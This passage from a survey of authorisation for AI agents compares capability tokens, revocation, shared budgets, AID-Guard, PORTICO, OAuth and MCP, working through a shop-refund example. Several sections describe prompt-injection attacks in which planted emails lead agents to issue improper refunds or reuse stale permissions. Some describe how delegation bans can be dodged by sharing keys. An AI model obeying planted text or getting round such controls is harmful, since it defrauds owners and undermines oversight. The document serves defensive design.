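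None of these rules forces an agent to narrow a grant, since a full copy is no wider than the original. UCAN has a feature called Powerline that lets an agent pass on all the grants it will receive in future. This could help an organisation route every permission through one auditing agent, but the UCAN specification warns developers to use it with care.

### Limits that are hard to compare

Kroehl's Agent Authorization Envelope has more detailed comparison rules. A limit with a lower number can still be higher if the currency changes. For example, 40 Kuwaiti dinars are worth more than 50 euros, so the verifier must reject a change of currency unless somebody has configured a conversion.

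Rate limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the owner allows ten refunds an hour and the support agent passes on a limit of 100 a day. The new limit is lower on average, at about four an hour, but it allows all 100 refunds within one hour. Kroehl therefore requires both limits to use the same time window, unless the parties have agreed how to compare different windows.

An agent also can't make a required constraint optional, because a verifier could then ignore it. If the verifier cannot tell whether a new limit is at least as strict as the old one, it must reject the grant. This sometimes blocks harmless grants, such as one that replaces a limit of ten refunds an hour with five a day. The new limit is stricter, but the verifier would reject the grant because the time windows differ.

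### Dropping the excess or rejecting the grant

If the sub-agent holds a €20 grant but signs one for €30, a system can ignore the extra €10 or reject the new grant. Macaroons ignore the extra amount. Kuri's Vouchsafe does too, because it intersects the scopes along a path. For example, if an agent with permission to refund and look up orders passes on "refund and send email", the recipient can only refund. KYA-OS and Kroehl's envelope reject the grant and every request that depends on it.

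Both approaches keep the helper within €20, and neither turns a €30 request into a €20 refund. They differ on a €15 request. A system that drops the excess would pay it, so a careless but harmless grant doesn't interrupt the work. A system that rejects the grant would refuse it, which is inconvenient if the sub-agent made an honest mistake but useful if an attacker has hijacked the sub-agent, because the refusal alerts the owner before the attacker finds a request that fits.

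Rejecting a grant that is too wide also requires a way to compare its rules with those of the grant it came from, whereas dropping the excess only requires testing each request. A developer could get much of the benefit of both approaches by enforcing only the permissions that the two grants share and logging any new grant that is wider than the original.

Some systems handle an excessive request differently depending on which limit it exceeds. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) rejects a request for wider permissions but shortens an expiry time that is too late. If an agent's credential has one hour left and the agent requests a two-hour credential for a sub-agent, the sub-agent's credential lasts one hour.

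### ACAP: checking at delegation instead of at use

ACAP is an Internet-Draft in which a central issuer signs every credential, including the ones that agents request for each other. Permissions have the form `resource:action`, and an asterisk stands for any resource or any action. When an agent requests a credential for a sub-agent, the issuer applies a test called IsSubset, which works much like Bhardwaj's IsSubsetOf. For each requested permission, the parent credential must contain a permission whose resource and action are each either the same as the requested one or an asterisk.

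If the parent credential contains `email:read` and `email:draft`, the agent can pass on `email:read`. It can't pass on `email:send` or `email:*`, which includes sending. Like Bhardwaj's check, the test can't express amounts, so the €20 limit would have to come from somewhere else.

The service that finally receives the credential doesn't repeat the test. It checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time, whether the credential has been withdrawn, and whether the list of ancestors has the right length and ends with this credential. It must also check that the permissions cover the requested operation. The induction still works, but the issuer checks each hop as the chain grows. Verification therefore takes little computation, but every delegation needs the issuer, and a faulty or compromised issuer could widen a grant without the service noticing. The credential has no field for the holder's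 key, so on its own it works as a bearer token.

ACAP's more unusual feature is a hash of the instruction that started the task. Suppose the owner writes "Refund customers of shop A whose parcels are late". The issuer computes the SHA-256 hash of this text and puts the same hash in every credential in the chain. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and confirm that the issuer linked a credential to that instruction. An auditor could then compare the instruction with what the agents did.

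The hash doesn't prove that an action follows the instruction. If a planted email persuades the helper to refund a parcel that arrived on time, the helper's credential contains the same hash as it would for a genuine refund. Yakung's introduction gives the missing link to the original instruction as a reason services can't detect prompt injection, but the draft's security section says that a compromised agent can still use a legitimate credential. A service that has only the hash can't read the instruction. The hash is therefore evidence of where a credential came from, and limiting damage depends on the narrow permissions.

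### AAuth's case against the subset rule

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, rejects the subset rule for one kind of delegation. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and designed AAuth separately for agents. The draft uses the term "call chaining" for cases where a service that receives a request acts as an agent itself and calls another service. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service calls a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor the user's agent could do directly. Permission to charge a card is not a subset of permission to book a flight, so a strict subset rule would block an ordinary purchase.

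Richer (2012) proposed an early extension to OAuth in which a service exchanges the token it received for one to use at the next service, with a subset of the original rights. Designers could keep to this subset rule in the flight example by including both booking and charging cards in the original grant, but the user's agent would then have permission to charge cards when it only needs to book.

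AAuth relies on judgement instead. A "person server" represents the user. The user approves a mission, which describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. When the booking service wants to call the payment processor, it sends the person server its own identity and the token it received. The person server allows or refuses the call based on the mission, the agent's justifications and what has happened so far. Hardt argues that no policy engine can decide whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Hardt also points to UMA, an earlier standard for sharing resources across organisations, whose adoption stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant.

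This judgement can catch problems that a subset check cannot. An undeserved €15 refund at shop A lies within every grant in the helper's chain, but a person server that had a record of the parcel arriving on time could refuse it. The server can also approve a step that nobody foresaw when the task began.

With the subset rule, the owner can calculate before the task starts that no helper will ever refund more than €50 at once. AAuth's call chaining gives the owner no such fixed limit, because the limit depends on each authorisation decision. Hardt allows a person, an AI agent or a set of heuristics to make that decision, and the requesting agent supplies part of the evidence. A hijacked agent could therefore write a persuasive justification, and planted text might reach a model that makes the decision. The person server also has to be available for each new authorisation.

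The safeguard disappears altogether if there is no mission and the original token came from the server that represents the resource. That server then decides about the next call using only the resource's policy, without involving any person server. According to Hardt's draft, the user's person server must require a mission if it is to see every hop.

The flight example is a good argument against forcing all authority into one chain, but a weaker one against the subset rule. The user could give the booking service separate permission to charge the card up to a limit, and the subset rule could then apply to the booking and the payment independently. AP2 does something similar with its checkout and payment mandates. Separate permissions work when the user knows beforehand that a payment will be needed. Hardt's approach is more attractive when agents discover which services they need while working.

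The disagreement also matters less for the shop, where the sub-agent does part of the support agent's own job. AAuth handles this case differently from call chaining. The support agent requests each token for the sub-agent, and can refuse or narrow the request. The person server evaluates the request against the support agent's own grant. Zagidulin and Caballero note that no signed chain enforces the narrowing, so the service has to trust the servers that issued the token.

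### Why capability designers distrust "do not delegate further"

Owners often want to forbid a sub-agent from delegating to anyone else. Kroehl cites guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that recommends making agents' permissions non-transferable. Yet zCap, UCAN and KYA-OS have no standard way to express such a ban, though Zagidulin and Caballero deliberately don't count this as a fault.

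Their reason is that a ban is easy to get around. The sub-agent could give the helper its private key, or accept the helper's requests and sign them as its own. In either case, the verifier can identify only the sub-agent, so the helper doesn't appear in the log and the owner can't stop it without also stopping the sub-agent. If the sub-agent shares its key, the helper also gets the full €20 limit on each of shop A's orders, whereas an open delegation could have limited it to €5 on order 3108.

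The argument against banning delegation is strongest for agents that need help to finish their work, because a ban gives them a reason to hide that help. Keeping the key in a separate signing component makes it much harder to share, but the sub-agent can still relay other agents' requests. A ban therefore can't guarantee that only the sub-agent influences its refunds, though it does prevent other agents from presenting grants of their own.

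Several designs limit the length of the chain instead. Kroehl's envelope allows delegation only if the owner's grant permits it and sets a maximum depth. With a depth of one, the support agent could authorise the sub-agent, but the sub-agent couldn't authorise the helper. ACAP allows at most ten delegations in a chain, and AAuth doesn't let sub-agents have sub-agents. Such limits can stop a faulty agent from starting an endless chain of agents, and they keep verification short. They are open to the same workaround as a complete ban.

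Zagidulin and Caballero would also like formats to support a polite request. The owner could write "please don't delegate outside the company", and an agent that had to do it anyway could record why. The verifier would still accept the grant, so the agent would have no reason to hide the outside helper. None of the three formats has such a field yet.

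## What must be checked at the moment of use that a signed token cannot show?

The refund token the issuer signed at 09:00 is unchanged at 15:00, even if the owner has since withdrawn it, the agent has spent most of the €200, or the customer's parcel has arrived. The signature proves only what the owner granted, so the verifier has to look up the rest in records that change during the day. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) calls a grant with a valid signature "verified", but calls an action "authorized" only once it has also passed local policy and the verifier has set money aside for it in a shared record.

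### Withdrawing a grant early

Suppose the owner notices odd refunds at 14:00 and wants to stop the agent at once, four hours before the token expires. The verifier in front of the payment service needs a way to receive that decision. Zagidulin and Caballero compare how existing formats do this, and the table applies those methods to the refund token.

| Method | How the verifier learns of the revocation | What happens when the network fails |
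|---|---|---|
| **At the resource** (zCap) | The owner tells the verifier, which keeps its own list | The verifier can still read its list, but if the owner can't reach the verifier, refunds continue until 18:00 |
| **Status list** (KYA-OS) | The issuer changes one bit in a published list, which the verifier fetches | KYA-OS treats a list it can't fetch as a revocation, so an outage also stops genuine refunds |
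| **Authorisation server** (OAuth) | The verifier asks the server whether the token is still valid | The verifier can't check opaque tokens at all. If it checks signed tokens by itself, it keeps working but misses the revocation |
| **Short expiry** | The verifier needs only a clock | The agent can't renew its token, so genuine work stops when the current one expires. Until then, a hijacked agent can carry on too |

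In every format surveyed, someone has to reach a server to report a revocation or learn of one. A verifier that cannot reach the server must either refuse genuine requests or risk accepting a grant that the owner has withdrawn. The better choice depends on the action. The owner might accept an hour's risk for refunds of at most €50, but probably not for a change to the shop's payout account. An expiry time helps with all of these methods because it limits the damage from a missed revocation and lets the verifier delete old entries from its revocation list.

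The formats also differ on who may revoke a grant. Any party in a zCap's delegation chain can revoke, including the agent that holds the last grant. KYA-OS doesn't let the holder revoke its own grant, which is inconvenient if the holder discovers a leaked key.

If the support agent has already authorised a sub-agent, whether revoking the support agent's grant also stops the sub-agent depends on the system. It does in zCap and KYA-OS, but OAuth has no such rule. Schrock makes the issuer choose one of two modes and sign the choice into the grant. In "direct" mode, existing sub-agents keep what they have received. In "cascade" mode, they can do nothing new. Direct mode would suit an owner who is replacing the support agent and wants its sub-agents to finish their work. Cascade mode would suit an owner who thinks an attacker has hijacked the support agent. But the issuer has to choose before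 anyone knows why the owner will revoke the grant.

An owner who can't tell which agent is at fault could use the draft's optional emergency freeze, which blocks all new actions under a whole group of grants. An automatic fraud detector can have permission to start a freeze, but that permission must not allow it to end one.

### Replays and retries

A verifier that stores the nonces of past requests can reject a copy of an earlier request. With two verifiers, this works only if they share their stored nonces, since otherwise an attacker could send the copy to the verifier that didn't receive the original.

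Legitimate software also repeats requests, usually because a reply never arrived. Schrock's draft gives each attempted action an operation ID, and the shared record rejects any ID already used under the same grant, regardless of the first attempt's outcome. Software that gets no reply must query the original operation and must not retry under a new ID.

This still doesn't prevent a customer from getting the same refund twice. If the model mistakenly writes two calls to refund €45 on order 3108 during a long conversation, the software gives them different IDs and both can pass. Schrock leaves this problem to whoever runs the system. The shop would need another record, such as a list of orders already refunded.

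### A budget shared by two servers

Suppose the payment service runs two copies of the verifier on separate servers to handle more traffic. The support agent has refunded €150 of its €200 limit. Two requests for €40 then arrive at the same moment, one at each server. Each server reads €150 from the record, calculates that €40 more makes €190, and approves the refund. The total reaches €230 because each server relied on a figure that the other was about to change.

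Schrock's remedy is to reserve the amount in one shared record before acting. The record keeps the total budget, the amount already consumed and the amount reserved for payments that haven't started, so that

$$\text{remaining} = \text{total} - \text{consumed} - \text{reserved}.$$

The database checks the remaining amount and makes the reservation in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The two refunds then go as follows:

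| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both requests arrive** | €150 | €0 | €50 |
| **Server 1 reserves €40** | €150 | €40 | €10 |
| **Server 2 tries to reserve €40 and fails** | €150 | €40 | €10 |
| **Server 1 starts its payment** | €190 | €0 | €10 |

This works only if both servers use the same record. Separate records compared in the evening would reveal the overspending too late to prevent it. Where a shared record is impractical, the draft requires the issuer either to restrict the grant to one server or to describe the limit as applying to each server separately. The shop could set a limit of €100 per server, which keeps the total within €200, but one server might then refuse a refund while the other was still below its limit.

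The same bookkeeping stops an agent with a €200 budget from giving ten sub-agents €200 each, which the subset rule alone allows. In Schrock's draft, delegation transfers money from the agent's budget instead of copying the limit. If the support agent gives €60 to each of three sub-agents, it has €20 left and can't give €60 to a fourth. But a sub-agent with few complaints may hold money that a busier one needs.

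### When the outcome of a payment is unknown

Suppose server 1 sends the €40 refund and the connection drops before it receives an answer. The server then has no record of whether the refund went through. If it did and the server returns €40 to the budget, the agent can exceed €200. If the server sends the refund again, the customer may receive €80.

The draft avoids both errors by counting the money as spent just before the server contacts the payment service. In the same step, the database confirms that the reservation hasn't passed its deadline and that nobody has revoked the grant. If the outcome remains unknown, the €40 still counts as spent. The server can restore the money only if the record proves that the payment never started, for example because the server crashed while the reservation was waiting. No payment may start after the reservation's deadline, so a record with no start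 by then proves that the payment never started. Even then, nobody can reuse the operation ID.

The shop may therefore lose €40 of the day's refund budget for a payment that never happened. This loss is minor because it is easier for the owner to issue another grant than to recover money from a customer.

Schrock's proposal is still an individual Internet-Draft, now in its sixth revision, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Schrock's team has built a prototype and tested it against simultaneous overspending, replay and expired grants. One test also confirms that two separate records can each allow the full budget to be spent. The prototype checks for revocation when it makes a reservation but not when the payment starts, so a revocation in between would not stop the payment. The only method the draft requires for proving possession is a reusable secret, which Schrock calls "bearer-equivalent".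 The prototype doesn't yet support the safer option, a signature on each request.

### Permission that outlives its task

An expiry time is a guess about when a job will end. If the support agent finishes the day's complaints at 15:00, it can still issue refunds until its token expires at 18:00, though it no longer needs to. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and proposes PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws temporary permissions when the work they were for is done.

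Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the files and commands the agent can use from the beginning, those it may request later, and those it may never use. It also lists the events that end a temporary permission. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its tests.
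2. It tries to read some notes on packaging, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids them.
3. It requests `src/serialization.py`, which the contract lists as available on request. PORTICO creates temporary handles (references to entries in its own table) for reading and editing the file.
4. The agent edits the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
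6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

The event that ends the permission must come from a source the model doesn't control, such as a test that PORTICO ran, the software that manages the workflow, or a person. The permission doesn't end just because the model writes that the subtask is complete. An agent also can't reopen a closed permission by asking again, unless a new trusted event justifies it.

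To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In one test, both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them all. In six cases where a prepared script tried to write with an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version blocked none. The results were the same in six cases where the model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to change files, alter a Git repository or contact a website.

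These perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, since the other version had no way to revoke permissions. They show that PORTICO's revocation works and that the old permissions were usable, but they don't measure how often a hijacked agent would find and exploit one, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they do.

The results for ordinary work are more informative, because they show how much work the restrictions prevent. In 185 runs of coding tasks that often needed extra files, agents completed 161 (87%) with PORTICO and 180 (97%) with a fixed list of allowed tools. They completed only 21% with a version of PORTICO that couldn't grant extra permissions, so the temporary permissions recovered most of the lost work. On real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 with a version that didn't revoke permissions. Some contracts ended a permission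 too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

It is less clear whether hiding unavailable options from the model helps. In one set of 20 runs, agents that could see a broad menu made 84 forbidden attempts, compared with 67 under PORTICO. The monitor blocked them all. In a smaller set, agents with the broad menu made fewer forbidden attempts, 39 compared with 48 under PORTICO.

### When circumstances change after approval

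A refund can be wrong by the time it happens, even if the grant is valid, unspent and still needed. Suppose the verifier confirms at 15:00 that the courier has lost a parcel, and the refund then waits in a queue until 15:10. If the courier finds and delivers the parcel at 15:05, the shop refunds a customer who has received the goods. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Shortening the wait makes it rarer, but Schrock points out that only another check just before the payment makes the decision correct.

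*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) builds this second check into the token. Like an insurer, Chen's system estimates how much an action might cost if it went wrong, reserves that amount from a shared budget, and issues a "toll-bounded" token for that exact action. The token contains a hash of the records behind the estimate. If those records have changed when the agent uses the token, the hash no longer matches, and the system must make a new estimate or fall back on something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. For the lost parcel, the hash would need to cover the courier's delivery record. A hash of the whole customer database would also detect the change, but would void the token whenever anybody updated an address.

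*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a similar last step without the insurance. In its profile, approving an action doesn't give anyone the power to carry it out, but the approval can lead to a separate execution grant that works only once and only for the action in its final form. The system checks current conditions when someone redeems the grant. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to redeem the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 trials ran a revocation and a redemption at the same time, and all ended in a valid state. The test program kept its records in one computer's memory, so these results don't cover crashes or several servers.

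A short gap always remains between when the verifier checks and when the payment service acts. Only the service can close that gap, by testing the condition and making the change in one step. Many web services can do this with version numbers. For example, the caller asks for a change to version 7 of an order, and the service refuses if the order is now at version 8.

### AID-Guard: one approval for one exact request

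*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) combines most of these checks in one design. In its example, a user approves a reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. A hijacked agent could change the recipient after the approval. Even without tampering, the confirmation that the email was sent may be lost, and a retry would send it again.

AID-Guard ties the approval to one exact request and lets the system claim it only once:

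1. The user approves and signs a list of exact effects. Trusted software, not the agent, builds the full request and records its hash.
2. The system links the request to the agent's current session.
3. It reserves one use of the approval and issues one capability for it.
4. The component that holds the email provider's password claims the capability. The database changes its status from "issued" to "claimed" in one step, so if several attempts arrive together, only one succeeds.
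5. Just before sending, the system confirms that the request still matches the hash. If the approval depends on a record that may change, the provider must check the record's version as part of the action.

Steps 2 to 4 each recheck the user's approval and everything else that may have changed, so a revocation between steps takes effect.

If no reply arrives, AID-Guard looks up the result with the provider using an idempotency key, a label that lets the provider recognise a repeated request and return the original result without acting again. The key doesn't help if the software sends a replacement under a new key, because the original could still arrive late and the provider could act on both. AID-Guard allows a replacement only after the provider has confirmed that the original had no effect and has permanently blocked it. The replacement uses the same reservation, so one approval still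 produces at most one email.

This recovers work that Schrock's rule would treat as lost, but only if the provider can permanently cancel a request and report its final state. With other providers, AID-Guard also treats the use as consumed.

The guarantee also requires every route to the provider to pass through AID-Guard. The prototype checks a list of 39 registered items, such as routes and credentials, but can't find a route missing from that list. Tong and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the gateway, the database or the signing keys, that the software interprets requests and policies correctly, and that the database puts simultaneous changes in a single order.

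Tong and colleagues tried 13 alterations to requests, credentials and records, and none caused an unauthorised effect. They also ran 210 trials with the test version of Stripe's payment service, and all ended as predicted. In 40 further trials with Stripe and the email service Resend, they cancelled a request and then sent a replacement, without producing a duplicate. They also raced a confirmation against a cancellation in 30 Stripe payments, but the cancellation took effect first every time, so they did not test what happens when the payment gets through first.

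AID-Guard was tested against hijacked agents using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. In the harshest test, the attacker controlled the agent completely and submitted 44 prepared attacks. All 44 succeeded without protection, but AID-Guard blocked every one and allowed all 44 legitimate requests used for comparison.

When real models read planted text, the benefit was smaller and the downside much larger. The table gives the results for 144 attack runs and 48 harmless runs per model.

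| | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash, unprotected** | 1 | 41 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash with AID-Guard** | 0 | 20 |
| **Qwen3 Max, unprotected** | 7 | 42 |
| **Qwen3 Max with AID-Guard** | 0 | 25 |

A much simpler defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, also stopped every attack on DeepSeek, and the model still completed 41 harmless tasks. But Spotlighting depends on how the model responds to the marks. When Tong and colleagues told Qwen to carry out the 44 attacks, 29 succeeded against Spotlighting and none against AID-Guard.

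Most of the added failures on harmless tasks came from requiring an exact match. AID-Guard caused 38 failures on harmless tasks that the models had completed without it, and in 33 of them the model called an approved tool with different argument values. In a later experiment, Tong and colleagues compared exact approvals with approvals that set typed limits and allowed up to three uses. With the limits, DeepSeek completed 22 of 48 harmless tasks instead of 12, and Qwen completed 26 instead of 17. None of the 864 attack runs in that experiment succeeded. This suggests that a refund approval could cover a range of amounts for one order, with AID-Guard still fixing the exact amount before each payment.

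AID-Guard is also slow. A typical action took 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without it, and recovering from a lost reply took about ten seconds. Repeated checks and database writes account for most of the extra time, so better engineering could probably reduce it. The low completion rates may be harder to fix, because the approved requests in the main AgentDojo tests came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user would have to approve the right requests without one.

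## How do capabilities compare with access lists, roles, policy engines and OAuth?

Most companies that deploy an agent already control access another way, usually with roles, a policy engine or OAuth. Whether capabilities are worth adding depends on how those systems would handle the agent's requests.

### One refund, seven checks

Suppose the support agent now answers email for both shops, so the company lets it refund orders in both. (If it served only shop A, an administrator could remove its access to shop B, and every authorisation model below would block a refund there.) An email arrives in shop A's mailbox, and the agent's software starts a task for shop A. The email contains a planted instruction to refund €45 on order 5521, which belongs to shop B, and the language model writes the refund call.

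With an access list, the payment service checks that the support agent is on the list of those who may refund shop B's orders, then makes the refund. Ordinary lists record names and actions but not amounts, so the service would allow a €900 refund as well as a €45 one.

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, and roles to users. An administrator gives the agent the role "refund clerk", which has permission to refund orders in both shops. One change to the role then applies to every clerk. The agent has the role whichever email it is reading, so the refund goes through. Some role systems let a program switch on only the roles it needs for a session. That would stop the refund if each shop had its own role and the software switched on only shop A's before the model read the email.

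Attribute-based control uses rules about facts, such as "an agent may refund up to €50, before 18:00, on orders of any shop it serves". This rule limits the amount and the time, but it allows a refund on order 5521 because the agent serves shop B.

Such rules also depend on whoever maintains the facts they refer to. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied a data-sharing agreement whose policy referred to the sensitivity class of each field. They made 90 separate edits and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six edits changed only a field's class, not the policy's text. All six changed what the system authorised, but a tool that compares versions of a policy flagged none of them. A capability for "orders of shop A" has a similar weakness, because an agent that can edit order records could move order 5521 to shop A.

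Relationship-based access control stores the facts as links in a graph. The agent belongs to the support team, the team works for shop B, and order 5521 belongs to shop B. These links form a path from the agent to the order, so the system allows the refund. Google's Zanzibar works this way for services such as Gmail and YouTube, and SpiceDB is an open-source alternative. A new agent that joins the team can immediately reach everything the team can. Zagidulin and Caballero consider this dangerous, because one new link can change permissions that nobody was thinking about.

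A policy engine moves the rules out of each application into a separate component. The company could write them in Cedar, the policy language whose analyser can compare two policies. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines how a service asks an engine for a decision. For the planted refund, the service would send something like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support" },
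  "action":   { "name": "refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "5521" },
  "context":  { "amount_cents": 4500 }
}
```

If the Cedar policy lets the support agent refund orders in both shops, the engine allows the request. It could deny the request if it had more information. For example, the software that opens the mailbox could add `"task_shop": "A"` to the context, and the policy could require the order to come from that shop.

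Another remedy is Cedarling, a small engine built on Cedar, which treats the person and the software as separate parties and can require both to have permission. If the agent were working for a manager with authority only over shop A, the refund would fail. Zagidulin and Caballero classify rules like these as mitigation, because an administrator has to write a rule for each situation.

A capability verifier reads the token sent with the request and ignores the agent's other permissions. The software started this task with only shop A's token, which doesn't cover order 5521, so the verifier refuses the refund. If the software kept tokens for both shops and searched for one that fitted the call, the refund would go through here too.

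| Model | Where the authority sits | What the decision reads | €45 refund on order 5521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access list** | a list beside each resource | the caller's identity and the list | allowed |
| **Roles** | a central directory of roles | the caller's active roles | allowed, unless only shop A's role is active |
| **Attributes** | rules and the records they refer to | facts about the agent, order, amount and time | allowed, unless a rule compares the order with the task |
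| **Relationships** | a central graph | a path from the agent to the order | allowed |
| **Cedar through AuthZEN** | the verifier's policy store | subject, action, resource and context | allowed, unless a rule compares the order with the task |
| **OAuth** | an authorisation server, which issues tokens | the token's validity, audience and scope, then the service's own rules | allowed if the scope covers refunds in general |
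| **Capability** | a signed token that the agent's side holds | the token, the signed request and current records | refused, if the software supplies only shop A's token |

Most of these models can refuse the refund if trusted software supplies the check with the identity of the shop the task is for. Capabilities make this information compulsory, because a request without a token fails. The other models work without it, so if a developer forgets to supply it, the system still passes every ordinary test.

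### OAuth's scopes, structured requests and token exchange

Zagidulin and Caballero compare OAuth to a valet key, which starts the car but doesn't open the boot. A user approves an application's access at an authorisation server, which issues a token that the application presents to the service.

The token's **scope** is a list of short strings, such as `refunds:write`. Under OAuth, each service defines what these strings mean. The payment service could define `refunds:shop-a`, which would stop the refund on order 5521, but it would need a separate string for every limit on the amount.

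**Rich Authorization Requests**, an extension to OAuth, let the application ask for access with structured data instead. The shop's grant might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "shop": "A",
  "max_per_refund": { "amount": "50.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "max_total": { "amount": "200.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}]
```

The payment service would define the type `shop_refund` and enforce its fields. If the authorisation server also tied the token to a key, the token would be very similar to the capability token for shop A. But the extension doesn't define how to evaluate limits. Madhira's example is an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a week in total. One supplier might start the week on Monday while another counted the last seven days, and each might count only its own orders.

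**Token Exchange** lets the support agent delegate by sending its token to the authorisation server and requesting another for a sub-agent. The new token can carry fewer rights, and its `act` field can name the sub-agent as the party acting for the owner. If the sub-agent then obtains a token for a helper, the field can record both the sub-agent and the helper.

The holder of a zCap or UCAN grant can narrow it offline. In OAuth, the server must issue every new token and decide what it allows. The server could also keep a complete record of who delegated to whom, though Zagidulin and Caballero know of no deployment that exposes one.

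A central server suits a single company. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Token Exchange assumes one organisation or an existing relationship between several. An agent at one company may call an agent at a second, which then uses a tool at a third, and the third company's server may have no information about the first company.

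### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) lists the next as due on 30 March 2027.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and covers only servers that agents reach over HTTP. Software that talks to a local server through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment. For a payment server on the web, the process works as follows:

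1. The agent's software calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and says where to find its authorisation server and, ideally, which scope the software needs.
2. The software opens a browser, and the owner approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for this particular MCP server.
4. The software sends the token with every request. The server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.
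5. If a later call needs another scope, the server names it, and the software can request a new token.

In the third and fourth steps, the specification requires a server to reject tokens meant for other servers and forbids it from forwarding the agent's token to another service.

In the fifth step, the software should request its earlier scopes together with the new one to keep access it still needs. The agent's permissions can therefore grow during a long task, whereas Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO removes permissions as each part of the work ends.

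Developers still make most of the decisions about authorising individual actions. A server may set the required scope based on a call's arguments, so the payment server could require `refunds:shop-b` for order 5521. But the Model Context Protocol has no standard scopes for tools and no standard way to limit an amount, and it doesn't specify how the authorisation server works. The charter of its Authorization Interest Group still lists scopes for individual tools, Rich Authorization Requests and consent through chains of agents as topics to explore.

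The protocol's maintainers acknowledge part of this gap. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write that authorisation currently assumes a person who approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents whose user is absent. They plan to finish support for DPoP, the signed proof that ties a token to a key, and to define how agents identify themselves and delegate. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide to extensions, one optional extension already lets software obtain tokens without a user, and another lets a company control access centrally through its identity provider.

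People disagree about how much this leaves undone. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that companies don't need a fundamentally new model, because the July revision applies OAuth practices they already know. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* objects that OAuth establishes whether a token is valid, not whether a particular action should run. Cerbos has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a policy engine, but the refund on order 5521 illustrates the point.

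Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose filling the gap with COAZ, a draft profile that translates each tool call and its arguments into an AuthZEN request. A policy engine evaluates the request before the tool runs, so it can take the order number and amount into account. Zagidulin and Caballero note that this improves the request without changing whose permissions determine the decision, so an agent with authority over both shops would still be approved.

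Researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 reachable MCP servers, of which 3,233 (41%) exposed their tools without any authentication, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*. Any of the seven models would be an improvement for those servers. The researchers also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They published in May, before the current specification, which discourages the automatic registration method behind many of those flaws.

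### The foundation's scorecard

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's survey, edited by Zagidulin and Caballero, compares these systems on seven required criteria and one optional one. Its working group agreed on a release candidate on 17 November 2026, but the foundation's steering committee has not yet approved it. The table gives the survey's main verdicts and groups zCap and UCAN together because they received the same ones.

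| Criterion | zCap and UCAN | KYA-OS | OAuth | AAuth | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can an agent pass on only part of its authority?** | yes | yes | only through the server | partial | partial | no |
| **Can others tell the agent from the party responsible for it?** | partial | yes | yes, with key-based client authentication | yes | yes | partial |
| **Does it resist confused deputies?** | yes | yes | partial | in three of four modes | no | no |
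| **Can it express policies?** | partial | partial | partial | partial | yes | partial, with draft extensions |
| **Can agents delegate in chains?** | yes | yes | partial | yes | no | no |
| **Does it work across organisations?** | yes | partial | yes | yes | partial | no |
| **Can someone in the chain revoke a grant?** | yes | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial, in a draft |
| **Does the presenter prove possession of a key? (optional)** | yes | yes | optional | yes | no | no |

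Capability formats do best on delegation, while identity and policy systems do better on accountability and expressing rules. No system fully meets all seven required criteria.

Some of the verdicts compare tools with different purposes. AuthZEN is a way to send authorisation questions to a policy engine, so it has no reason to include a delegation format. Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge this, but insist that its failure to prevent confused deputy problems is a real weakness, because the engine decides based on the agent's standing permissions.

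The choice of criteria also favours capabilities. Most come from a list of requirements for sharing by Stiegler, a capability researcher. Karp, a capability advocate, contributed to the survey. The criteria don't cover whether an auditor can list everyone with access, or how many companies already have staff who can run the system.

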